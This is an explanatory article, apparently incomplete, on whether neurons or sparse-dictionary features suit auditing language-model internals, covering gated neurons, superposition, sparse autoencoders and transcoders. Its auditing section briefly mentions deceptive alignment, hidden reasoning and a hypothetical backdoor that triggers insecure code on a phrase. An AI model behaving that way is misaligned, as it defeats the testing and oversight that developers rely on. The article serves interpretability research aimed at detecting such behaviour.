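# Is the Neuron the Right Unit for Auditing a Model's Internals?

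## Neurons, learned features and what an audit needs from them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers break a trained network into parts, try to work out what each part does, and test whether they were right. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers choose how to train these models but do not design the mechanisms that training produces. One use of the field is auditing, which means inspecting a model for behaviour that its developers did not intend or do not know about.

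An auditor who looks inside a model has to choose which parts to examine. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into three steps: decomposing the network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. A bad choice of parts in the first step undermines the other two. Researchers started with neurons, the network's individual hidden units, but soon found that some were polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. One neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field then moved to learned features, which a second network extracts from the activity of the first.

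The argument over neurons reopened in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early evidence against neurons and could study the network directly. In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, answered three standing objections to neurons. Judging the dispute requires a fairly exact idea of what a neuron in a current language model is.

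### Inside a transformer block

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, in a design called the transformer. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which processes each token's vector separately.

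The usual picture of how these layers fit together comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. No layer replaces a token's vector. Each takes a linear transformation of it as input, computes something, and adds the result back in:

vector after the block = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

They call this running sum the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative. After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A higher score makes that token more likely to come next.

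The neurons are in the MLP layer, which expands the token's vector into a wider list, applies a nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to the width of the stream. The wide list typically has about four times as many entries as the stream, and each entry is one neuron's activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta used in many of these experiments, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 blocks, or 458,752 in all.

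### One neuron, worked through

Textbook neurons compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace it by zero if it is negative. That function is called ReLU, and it gives a neuron only one way to be active. Most current language models use gated neurons instead, commonly of a type called SwiGLU, and these are odder. As Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, lay out, a gated neuron has two sets of input weights and one set of output weights. With x for the vector that enters the layer:

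activation = SiLU(gate · x) × (up · x)

The dot stands for multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which measures how far x points along the neuron's gate weights or its up weights. SiLU(z) is z / (1 + e^(−z)). It is almost z for large positive z and almost zero for large negative z, and in between it dips to a minimum of about −0.28. The neuron then multiplies its activation by one fixed output vector, w, and the layer adds the product to the residual stream.

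Suppose the gate input is 2 and the up value is −1.5. SiLU(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × −1.5, or about −2.64. If the neuron's output vector w begins (0.5, −1, 0, …), the neuron adds (−1.32, 2.64, 0, …) to the stream, which is w scaled up and with its sign reversed. The gate input and the up value can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases.

| Gate input | SiLU of gate | Up value | Activation | Added to the stream |
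|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.5 | 2.64 | 2.64 w |
| 2 | 1.76 | −1.5 | −2.64 | −2.64 w |
| −2 | −0.24 | 1.5 | −0.36 | −0.36 w |
| −2 | −0.24 | −1.5 | 0.36 | 0.36 w |

When the gate input is positive, the gate is "open" and the up value determines which way the neuron pushes. When the gate input is negative, only a small signal leaks through. An open gate can therefore produce two strong and opposite effects, and the inputs that cause one need not resemble the inputs that cause the other, so researchers now often describe the two sides of a neuron separately. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) defines a neuron pole as each sign of a neuron's activation. Cammarata counts poles rather than neurons when estimating how many have one main function.

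Some neurons in real models affect the output through negative activations. Shone and Dunlap describe one in the 28th layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding −w. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. A reader of that description would conclude that the neuron has no coherent role, though its effect on the output is the same in both cases.

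Separating a neuron's positive and negative activations may still be too coarse. Gerstner and Schütze examined a neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training data, whose output vector points towards the token "again". They expected mostly positive activations, but 67.7% were negative with the gate open, typically just before some other adverb, such as "meanwhile" or "instead". The cases where "again" was a plausible next word had both inputs negative (the bottom row of the table), a combination that occurred 17.34% of the time. These activations are positive, but so are others, with the gate open, in which the researchers found no pattern. A tool that lists only a neuron's largest positive and negative activations would have missed the "again" cases. The question "what does this neuron respond to?" can therefore have up to four answers, and some older descriptions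 may seem muddled because they looked for only one.

### Why neurons have axes and the residual stream does not

A basis is a set of axes for describing vectors. Rotating the axes changes a vector's coordinates but not the vector. For many purposes one basis is as good as another, so no single coordinate deserves special attention. A privileged basis is one that the model's architecture makes different from the others.

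A layer of two ReLU neurons is enough to show how that happens. ReLU works on each number separately, so it turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so the layer's output depends on where the axes lie, and those axes are the neurons. In a SwiGLU layer, the SiLU and the multiplication of gate by up also work number by number, so rotating the space of neuron activations changes the network there too.

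The residual stream has no such step. Every layer reads it and adds to it through matrices, so rotating the stream and adjusting all the matrices to match leaves the model's computation unchanged. The stream's coordinates are therefore arbitrary, and there is no particular reason to expect the 500th one to stand for anything. The sum of the neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by its neuron's activation, is in this space too. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier comparisons of "neurons" with learned features used the coordinates of that sum instead of the activations themselves. This is partly why neurons did poorly in those comparisons.

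The argument about the stream rests on the architecture, and trained models depart from it somewhat. Some coordinates take values up to twenty times larger than any other, which should not happen if the axes are arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 such coordinates out of 1,280. They rotated a trained model at random and its performance barely changed, so the model did not need those axes. They also trained models with random rotations built in, and these performed as well as the original. They provisionally attributed the large values, by elimination, to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales its updates coordinate by coordinate.

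None of this shows that any neuron represents a concept, meaning a property of the input or output that a person can name. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align concepts with the axes, but whether training does so is an empirical question. For several years, most researchers believed that it mostly did not.

The alternative unit is the learned feature, which is one direction in a sparse dictionary. The dictionary is a large set of directions, fitted so that each activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of a few of them. Researchers adopted such dictionaries because of superposition, the proposal that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. If this is right, no single neuron need match a concept.

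### What an audit has to establish

The most direct way to check a model is to ask it to do harmful things and see whether it does. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, warn that such behavioural tests are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during testing while pursuing something else. Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but perhaps less than it used to. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Lindsey gives this as one reason to inspect activations directly.

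An audit of a model's internals can try to show that a harmful mechanism is present or that none exists. Suppose a model writes insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the request. An auditor who finds a unit that activates on the phrase, and stops the insecure code by switching the unit off, has shown that the mechanism is present, even if thousands of other units remain unexplained. If the auditor searches and finds nothing, that is evidence of a safe model only if the search covered the places where such a mechanism could be and the auditor would have recognised it there. Developers and regulators would most like to establish that no harmful mechanism exists, but this requires far more of the units. Barez and colleagues warn that guarantees built on incomplete understanding "may fail unexpectedly".

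Six tests for a unit follow from these two aims.

**Faithfulness.** The auditor's conclusions concern the model that people will use, so the unit has to be part of that model's computation or a close approximation of it. The model itself calculates a neuron's activation, whereas a learned feature comes from a second model that approximates the first with some error. Arora and colleagues measure faithfulness numerically for a circuit, a small set of units and connections meant to account for one behaviour. For example, given "The parents", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is". If the gap between the two logits is 5 in the intact model, 1 when every unit is ablated (held at its average activation), and 4.6 when every unit outside the circuit is ablated, the circuit's faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 0.9. A circuit made of neurons can still score badly if it contains the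 wrong ones.

**An audit needs to involve few units at a time**, because a person or an AI agent has to read the list of units that mattered. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons a model must keep on each token if its prediction error is to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest to the largest model in Gemma 3, Google's open family, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number, which an auditor has to care about, rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A single narrow behaviour needs far fewer. Arora and colleagues found that roughly a hundred neurons could control the choice between singular and plural verbs.

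**Description.** A unit is of little use if nobody can say what it does. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) lists ways in which neurons could have failed this test. A single neuron might have no identifiable role, the inputs that drive it to extreme values might be too varied to describe briefly, or the descriptions might be too loose to predict when and how strongly it activates. Prediction is the demanding part, because a vague description can fit almost any set of examples after the fact. As the "John" neuron shows, a description should also cover how the unit affects the output.

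**Repeatability.** Two auditors who analyse the same model ought to find the same units. They will if the units are neurons, because neurons are fixed when training ends. A sparse dictionary is itself trained from a random starting point, so a second run may return different features. But one of the older complaints about neurons that Shone and Dunlap collect is that a neuron's explanation changes with the dataset used to produce it, so two auditors could agree on the unit and disagree about what it does.

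**Control.** A unit's activation may correlate with a behaviour without causing it. To test for causation, the auditor has to ablate the unit or force its activation up, and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the description predicts. These experiments also show when a description fits only the examples it was written from.

**Coverage.** The full set of units should leave little of the computation out. Arora and colleagues measure this for circuits and call it completeness. They ablate the circuit, keep everything else, and check that the behaviour disappears. A perfect circuit scores 0 on their scale; in the example above, a gap that stays near 5 would mean that other parts of the model can produce the behaviour without the circuit. A whole audit needs wider coverage than a single circuit does. A learned dictionary leaves out whatever ends up in its reconstruction error. The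 complete set of neurons covers everything in the MLP layers, but the attention layers have no neurons in this sense, so an auditor who reads only neurons sees the effects of attention indirectly, through what it feeds into them.

Neurons are faithful and repeatable by construction, but it is unclear whether an auditor can work with only a few of them and describe each one. Training a dictionary of learned features is an attempt to gain those two properties, though it may reduce faithfulness, repeatability and coverage.

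## How a network could store more concepts than it has neurons

Superposition is the theory that a neural network stores concepts as overlapping directions, which lets it store more concepts than it has neurons. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles to each other, but it has room for any number if some overlap is acceptable. In the same way, a space with thousands of dimensions has room for more directions than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that neural networks store concepts this way, and built a small network to show how it could work and when it fails.

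### Five concepts in two dimensions

The input to the toy model is a list x of n numbers, one for each concept, with 0 for any concept that is absent. A matrix W compresses the list to m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The transposed matrix Wᵀ expands the result back to n numbers, and the network then adds a bias b and applies ReLU:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b until the output matches the input as closely as possible. Each column of W is the direction that represents one concept. WᵀW is an n-by-n table of the dot products between these directions, so it shows how much each concept leaks onto every other. This leakage is called interference.

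With five concepts and two dimensions, the directions can be vectors of length 1 that point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Neighbouring directions have a dot product of cos 72°, or 0.31, and the others have one of cos 144°, or −0.81. If only one concept is active, with a value of 1, it adds 0.31 to each neighbour's output. A bias of −0.31 cancels this, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

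| Active concepts | WᵀWx for concepts 1 to 5 | Output with a bias of −0.31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the top row, concept 1 comes out at 0.69 instead of 1. The network can correct this by making every direction a fifth longer and setting the bias to −0.45. It can also recover two neighbouring concepts that are active together. The scheme fails when both neighbours of an inactive concept are active, as in the bottom row. Their leaks add up to 0.62 on the concept between them, twice what the bias removes, while the two active concepts nearly cancel each other, so only the inactive concept appears in the output.

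Whether this matters depends on how often concepts coincide. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active in about 2% of cases, and only about half of those are damaging. A network that gave its two dimensions to two concepts and ignored the other three would miss an active concept in 14% of cases, so superposition is clearly better here. If each concept were active half the time, two or more would coincide in 81% of cases and the pentagon would be useless. This is why the theory depends on sparsity, the condition that each concept is usually absent.

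In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues report that networks learn such arrangements during training, including opposite pairs, triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. Whether a concept ends up in superposition changes abruptly as its sparsity and its importance to the task vary, which they call a phase change. They caution that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Larger networks have far more room. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of the residual stream in Llama-3.1-8B, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, so one active concept leaks only slightly onto another. These leaks still accumulate, and a hundred active concepts would together leak about 0.16 onto an inactive one.

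The assumption that a concept is a direction, and that a longer vector along it means more of the same concept, deserves particular suspicion. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested it with steering vectors, which an experimenter adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector steered a language model towards a different task at each of four lengths. Adding together two vectors that each steered towards one task produced a vector that steered towards an unrelated task. Hewitt trained the vectors to have these effects, so the directions a model ordinarily uses may fit the assumption better, but nothing in the toy model suggests that such effects are possible.

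### Mixed neurons, crowded streams and shared computation

People have used superposition to mean, or to explain, at least three things. A neuron may be polysemantic, which a researcher can observe directly. The residual stream may hold more concept directions than it has dimensions. And the MLP layer may compute in superposition, calculating more separate functions than it has neurons. Each function is then spread over several neurons, and later layers recover the results from the combination. Only this third possibility would make it hopeless to read neurons one by one.

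The pentagon is evidence about the residual stream. The toy model stores its five concepts in two middle numbers, which resemble the stream because they go through no nonlinearity. The five outputs go through a ReLU, so they resemble neurons, but each serves a single concept. Elhage and colleagues also found that a small network can perform at least some kinds of computation in superposition. This makes shared computation possible in a language model, but doesn't show how much of it occurs.

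Mixed neurons are weak evidence for shared computation, because they can arise without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one neuron that is either on or off. Suppose every text contains exactly one of four clues, A, B, C or D, equally often, and each clue determines a different next token. If the neuron switches on for A alone, the model can predict the next token with certainty a quarter of the time and must otherwise split its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron switches on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron. This is not superposition, because the neuron's output is the same for A and B and no later layer could tell them apart. Bricken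 and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons still mixed concepts.

Two concepts can also end up sharing a neuron by chance. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) distinguish this from the "necessary" kind of sharing, where a network has more useful concepts than neurons. The chance kind can appear even when there are more than enough neurons, because the random starting weights happened to tie one neuron to two concepts and training strengthened both ties.

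To establish shared computation, a researcher would need to find a result that no single neuron carries and show that a later layer reads it from a combination of neurons. Most of the evidence that led the field away from neurons does not meet this standard.

### What InceptionV1 seemed to show

The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Researchers had interpreted its first layers with some success. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* sorts their neurons into families, often a dozen that detect the same thing in different orientations or colours. Deeper layers looked much harder to interpret. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their programme and hoped that someone could "unfold" a network into one with pure features.

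Their most famous example was the cat-and-car neuron, which Cammarata now thinks detects V shapes. The journalist 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, lists what else activates it, such as foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat. Round faces, balls and wheels lower its activation. On this account, researchers misread the neuron because they relied on images that an algorithm synthesised to activate it as strongly as possible. The training set was full of cats and dogs, so the algorithm kept adding whiskers and fur.

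This is a better description than "cats and cars", because it covers the neuron's negative side and makes predictions about new images. But such descriptions are easy to find after the fact, since almost any two objects have some shape in common. A fair test would give someone only the words "V shape" and measure how well that person predicts the neuron's response to images that weren't used to choose the description.

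The car-to-dog circuit mattered more because it was the only circuit that *Zoom In* presented as an example of superposition. A neuron that detected cars fed into neurons in the next layer that seemed to detect dogs. Olah and Cammarata took this to mean that the network stored "car" as a pattern across the dog neurons, and that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination". According to 高, Cammarata's team traced the circuit, cut its connections one at a time, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera. The car signal continues from there towards the circuits that classify cars and dogs.

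If the tracing is right, the circuit fails the test for shared computation, and the field has lost its founding example. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the right structure. But losing this example, even if it was the only one published, does not show that a network contains no others, and few people have looked for them since researchers moved to dictionaries.

In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn, and found 99 to 100% of those neurons easy to interpret. If a shortage of neurons had been the problem, these changes should not have fixed it, because they added no neurons. Better tools cannot be the whole explanation either, because Cammarata also retrained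 the original architecture and its deep layers were still hard to interpret.

Clean neurons are, however, easier to find in the last layer of an image classifier. InceptionV1 has 1,024 neurons there and sorts images into 1,000 classes, so the layer has little need to store more concepts than it has neurons. Cammarata addresses this by comparing networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. All were broadly legible, but the smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network had several for particular kinds. In a more drastic experiment, Cammarata cut an early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream around it, so information could not bypass it. All ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and loops, replacing ten neurons in the original network that had each detected curves at a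 different angle.

That contradicts the idea that networks start mixing unrelated things as soon as they run short of neurons. But it may be a weak test of the theory in *Toy Models of Superposition*, which predicts superposition only for rare concepts, and curves are common in photographs. Merging two angles of curve into "curve" also loses little information, whereas a network that has to keep unrelated facts apart can't save neurons by merging them.

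The same network also provides evidence on the other side. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders, the usual tool for learning a dictionary, to the early layers, which researchers had thought they understood. The autoencoders found features that filled some of the gaps between the angles covered by the known curve detectors, and they split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Cammarata blames InceptionV1's troubles on later layers that overflowed, but this result concerns early ones. Still, a curve at an angle between two detectors will presumably activate both a little, and a dictionary can place a direction there whether or not any later neuron uses it.

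### Recursive generalization

Cammarata does not claim that every neuron does exactly one thing, but proposes that most of the remaining mixed responses come from recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts with one concept and extends during training to related concepts, then to concepts related to those. A language model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". 高 describes a visual example, a neuron for fields of rapeseed that spread to other yellow things, to round things, to dogs standing in such fields, and then to broccoli. Someone who saw only the responses to rapeseed and broccoli would call the neuron polysemantic.

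With enough intermediate steps, a patient researcher could connect any two concepts, which would make recursive generalization impossible to disprove. But it can be tested because its predictions differ from those of superposition. In the pentagon, interference comes from concepts that are active together, so a network that packs concepts to avoid interference should group those that are rarely active at the same time. Since related concepts often are, superposition predicts that grouped concepts will have little to do with each other, whereas recursive generalization predicts that they will have a traceable link and be acquired one after another. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and says the second pattern has held everywhere so far. Another researcher could check this by using an early snapshot of the model to predict which concept a neuron will acquire next, before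 looking at a later snapshot.

In work from Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron in a language model contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's meaning on a given token is therefore usually unambiguous, which helps anyone who reads neurons in context. But superposition works only because concepts that share a dimension rarely coincide, and in the pentagon two or more of them did so about 2% of the time. Since we would expect few collisions under either explanation, the result bears on this question less than it first appears to.

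The difference between the two matters to an auditor mostly because it affects how hard the neuron's triggers are to find. An auditor who knows one trigger has a reasonable chance of thinking of the others if "do it yourself" grew out of "diy", but would have to try everything if the triggers are grouped arbitrarily.

### Evidence from language models

Two ratings from 2023 suggested that very few neurons in language models are interpretable. Bricken and colleagues studied a single-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The median neuron scored 0 on a 14-point rubric, which Cammarata says means that the rater could not form any hypothesis. An automated interpretability project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

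Both figures concern mixed responses, and both depend on the skill of the person or system explaining the neurons. The one-layer model is also an extreme case, because its 512 neurons had to do all the work that a larger model spreads over dozens of layers. But Cammarata's explanation for InceptionV1 helps little here. These models were already transformers, with a residual stream and other modern features, so an outdated architecture cannot explain why their neurons looked bad. The remaining possible explanations are weak tools, small models, or neurons that really do mix concepts.

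Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, came closer to testing for shared computation. They trained probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from a model's activations, and limited each probe to k neurons. The probes covered more than 100 concepts in seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, a single neuron was often enough to detect a concept. One neuron seemed to respond only to Python code, though the researchers thought firm conclusions of that sort were still "methodologically out of reach".

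In the early layers, by contrast, several neurons fired on the phrase "social security", but each also fired on many unrelated phrases, and only the combination of neurons identified the phrase. In toy models, superposition goes with large weights and negative biases, like the bias that cancels the leak in the pentagon. In this model, that pattern also suggested far more superposition in the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

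There are many more phrases than neurons, so if shared computation exists anywhere, one would expect it in early layers. No comparable evidence has replaced or refuted this result. It has the same gap as the car circuit. The researchers supplied the probe, so the result proves that the combination contains the information, but not that a later layer uses it. Gurnee and colleagues also define polysemanticity as a consequence of superposition. That definition was common at the time, but Bricken and colleagues' one-neuron example contradicts it.

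The InceptionV1 results show that mixed neurons can have ordinary causes and that a network under pressure can respond by generalizing. Language models may respond differently, because they have to keep apart a huge number of rare and specific things, and rarity favours superposition. The case therefore has to rest on evidence from language models themselves. Cammarata's preliminary estimate is that roughly 90% of neuron poles in one of them, Qwen3-32B, have one main function. Tigges and colleagues followed with a technical paper that calls neurons sparse, concisely describable and predictable.

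Some of the neurons' apparent selectivity may come from how tokens are sorted. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. inneratom-ai found that neurons in these experts look unusually selective on the tokens the router sends them. In two such models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

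Readable neurons would also be only a first step toward understanding a model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). That could be true even if every neuron had a clear description, because describing each neuron does not explain what thousands of them do together. Cammarata concedes that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

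### Where a language model would need to compress

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects a typical transformer that is well trained and close to full capacity to have superposition-type compression in the residual stream but none in the MLP neurons. Treating the two separately makes much of the evidence easier to reconcile.

All 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B write into a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. Even a single block has 14,336 neurons, too many for their output vectors to all be at right angles to one another. So even if every neuron had a single, distinct meaning, the stream would have to carry those meanings along overlapping directions.

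Linsefors's main argument against superposition in the neurons is that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The pentagon helps show why. A neuron that represents one concept can use its threshold to discard small leaks from the stream. If the neuron's activation is a mixture of concepts, no threshold separates the signal from the leak, and the layer writes its errors back into the stream, where the next layer reads them. A network could devote some of its neurons to correcting errors, but Linsefors thinks this is probably not worthwhile. Linsefors also notes that a method that splits up a model's weights finds fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there are neurons, though this count is reliable only if the method is.

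This falls short of a proof, and the essay's title claims no more than an expectation.

Noise does less harm when the concepts are rare. Each of the phrases in early layers, for example, is absent from almost every text, so collisions between them may be too infrequent to matter much to the network's performance.

Linsefors takes up the obvious objection that language models store more facts than they have neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) constructs, without any training, MLP layers that store facts at the best rate information theory allows. The number of parameters these layers need to store F facts is proportional to F log F. Storage is therefore limited by the number of parameters rather than neurons, and a single gated neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights.

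A model can also represent a fact with a combination of neurons that each keep one meaning. The 14,336 neurons in one block form about 103 million pairs, so a model could distinguish a great many facts using neurons for concepts such as "Gospel" and "author", without a neuron for any particular fact. Shone and Dunlap found something similar when they tried to make a model get facts wrong. They usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. An auditor could interpret such neurons individually but would still have to work out which of them act together.

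Other researchers at Anthropic start from the opposite premise. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) assume that each neuron contributes to several features of the computation, in ways that depend on context, and that researchers need a dictionary to separate them. Both groups agree about the residual stream, which has no privileged axes and far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. Even an auditor who trusts neurons completely therefore needs another way to find the directions in it.

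## How a sparse dictionary is learned and what it leaves out

A sparse dictionary is the usual tool for finding meaningful directions in the residual stream, and many researchers also use one on MLP layers instead of reading the neurons. In symbols, it represents an activation vector x as:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

The directions d and the constant offset b are the same for every token. The weights f are the activations of the M learned features, and almost all of them are zero on any one token. M is usually much larger than the number of dimensions, so many sets of weights give the same x, just as there are infinitely many ways to reach a point in the plane by moving along the pentagon's five directions. Allowing only a few active features narrows the choice of weights.

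Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore train a small network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), to estimate the combination in one pass. Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE to stronger methods partly because it can handle huge datasets. They were also concerned, as an auditor would be, that a stronger method might extract features the model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers.

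### From activations to features and back

Researchers first record activation vectors at one place in the model while it processes ordinary text. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion of them. The SAE handles each vector in two steps:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder matrix W_enc has one row per feature. The row's dot product with x, plus a bias, gives a score for how strongly the feature seems to be present, and the sparsity rule σ sets most scores to zero. The columns of the decoder matrix W_dec are the directions d. Adding them up, each multiplied by its activation, gives the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to reduce a loss:

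loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original vector x and its reconstruction. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and makes the reconstruction worse. The loss has no term for concepts or for what the model does with x afterwards. People or language models name the features later by looking at the text that activates each one.

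Designs differ mainly in the sparsity rule. Suppose four features have scores of 2.0, 0.9, 0.3 and −1.2.

| Rule | Resulting activations |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.0, 0.9, 0.3, 0 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | 2.0, 0.9, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds 0.5, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.5 | 2.0, 0, 0.3, 0 |

ReLU alone leaves too many features active, so the original design adds an L1 penalty, the sum of the activations. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction would lower this penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers fix the length at 1. The penalty also makes activations too small. If the correct activation is 1 and the penalty's weight λ is 0.4, the loss (1 − f)² + 0.4f is lowest at f = 0.8.

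TopK avoids this shrinkage by keeping the k highest scores at full size, with no L1 penalty. The BatchTopK variant applies the limit across a whole batch of tokens, so complicated tokens can have more active features than simple ones. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature and leaves scores above it unchanged. Its L0 penalty counts the active features. Because this count changes in jumps, it provides no useful gradient, so JumpReLU is trained with approximate gradients.

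### Width, sparsity and site

Whoever trains a dictionary also chooses its width (the number of features), its sparsity (how many are active on an average token) and the site in the model it is trained on. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models. For selected layers, the collection includes dictionaries with about 16,000 to 1 million features and an average of 10, 50 or 150 active per token. The sites are the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the MLP layer.

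Where a dictionary is trained in the model determines what its features can represent. A dictionary for the MLP output splits up what one layer adds, while one for the residual stream splits up everything that has accumulated by that point. The dictionary's width limits how many concepts can have their own direction, but the number of usable features can be smaller than the width. Barez and colleagues report that 10 to 50% of the features in a poorly tuned SAE may be "dead", meaning they almost never activate.

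Sparsity affects both how many features an auditor has to read and what kinds of errors those features make. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examined hundreds of dictionaries for features that detect a word's first letter. When few features were active per token, the first-letter features rarely activated on wrong words but missed many right ones. When many were active, they missed fewer right words but activated on more wrong ones. Two auditors using dictionaries of different sparsity could therefore both find a "begins with S" feature but disagree about whether it is active on a given word.

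### Imitating a layer with a transcoder

An SAE for the MLP output describes what the layer wrote, but not how the layer got there from its input. A transcoder addresses this by reading the input and predicting the output:

f = σ(W_enc x_in + b_enc)

predicted MLP output = W_dec f + b_dec

Its loss compares the prediction with the MLP layer's true output and again adds a sparsity penalty or limit. The result is a substitute layer that is usually wider than the original and has far fewer units active at a time. Like a neuron, each of its features reads from the residual stream and writes one direction back to it.

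Transcoders make it easier to calculate how features influence one another. If a researcher freezes the model's attention patterns and rescaling factors, an earlier feature's direct effect on a later feature's score is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction and the later feature's encoder row. An activation of 2 and a dot product of 0.3 would add 0.6 to the score. McDougall and colleagues also train skip transcoders, which add a matrix that maps the input directly to the output. This matrix captures the linear part of the layer's computation, and the features account for the rest.

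Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder reads from the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. This helps when a model builds up the same concept over several layers, which separate dictionaries would list several times. But a cross-layer transcoder for a model with L layers needs L encoders and L(L + 1)/2 decoders. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, a transcoder with 32 features per layer for every dimension of the stream would have about 300 billion. *Gemma Scope 2* includes cross-layer transcoders for only the two smallest of its five models.

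An auditor's main worry about any transcoder is that it may compute the layer's outputs by different steps than the layer does, because its loss rewards matching the outputs but not the steps. It may also be wrong on inputs unlike its training data.

### What the reconstruction misses

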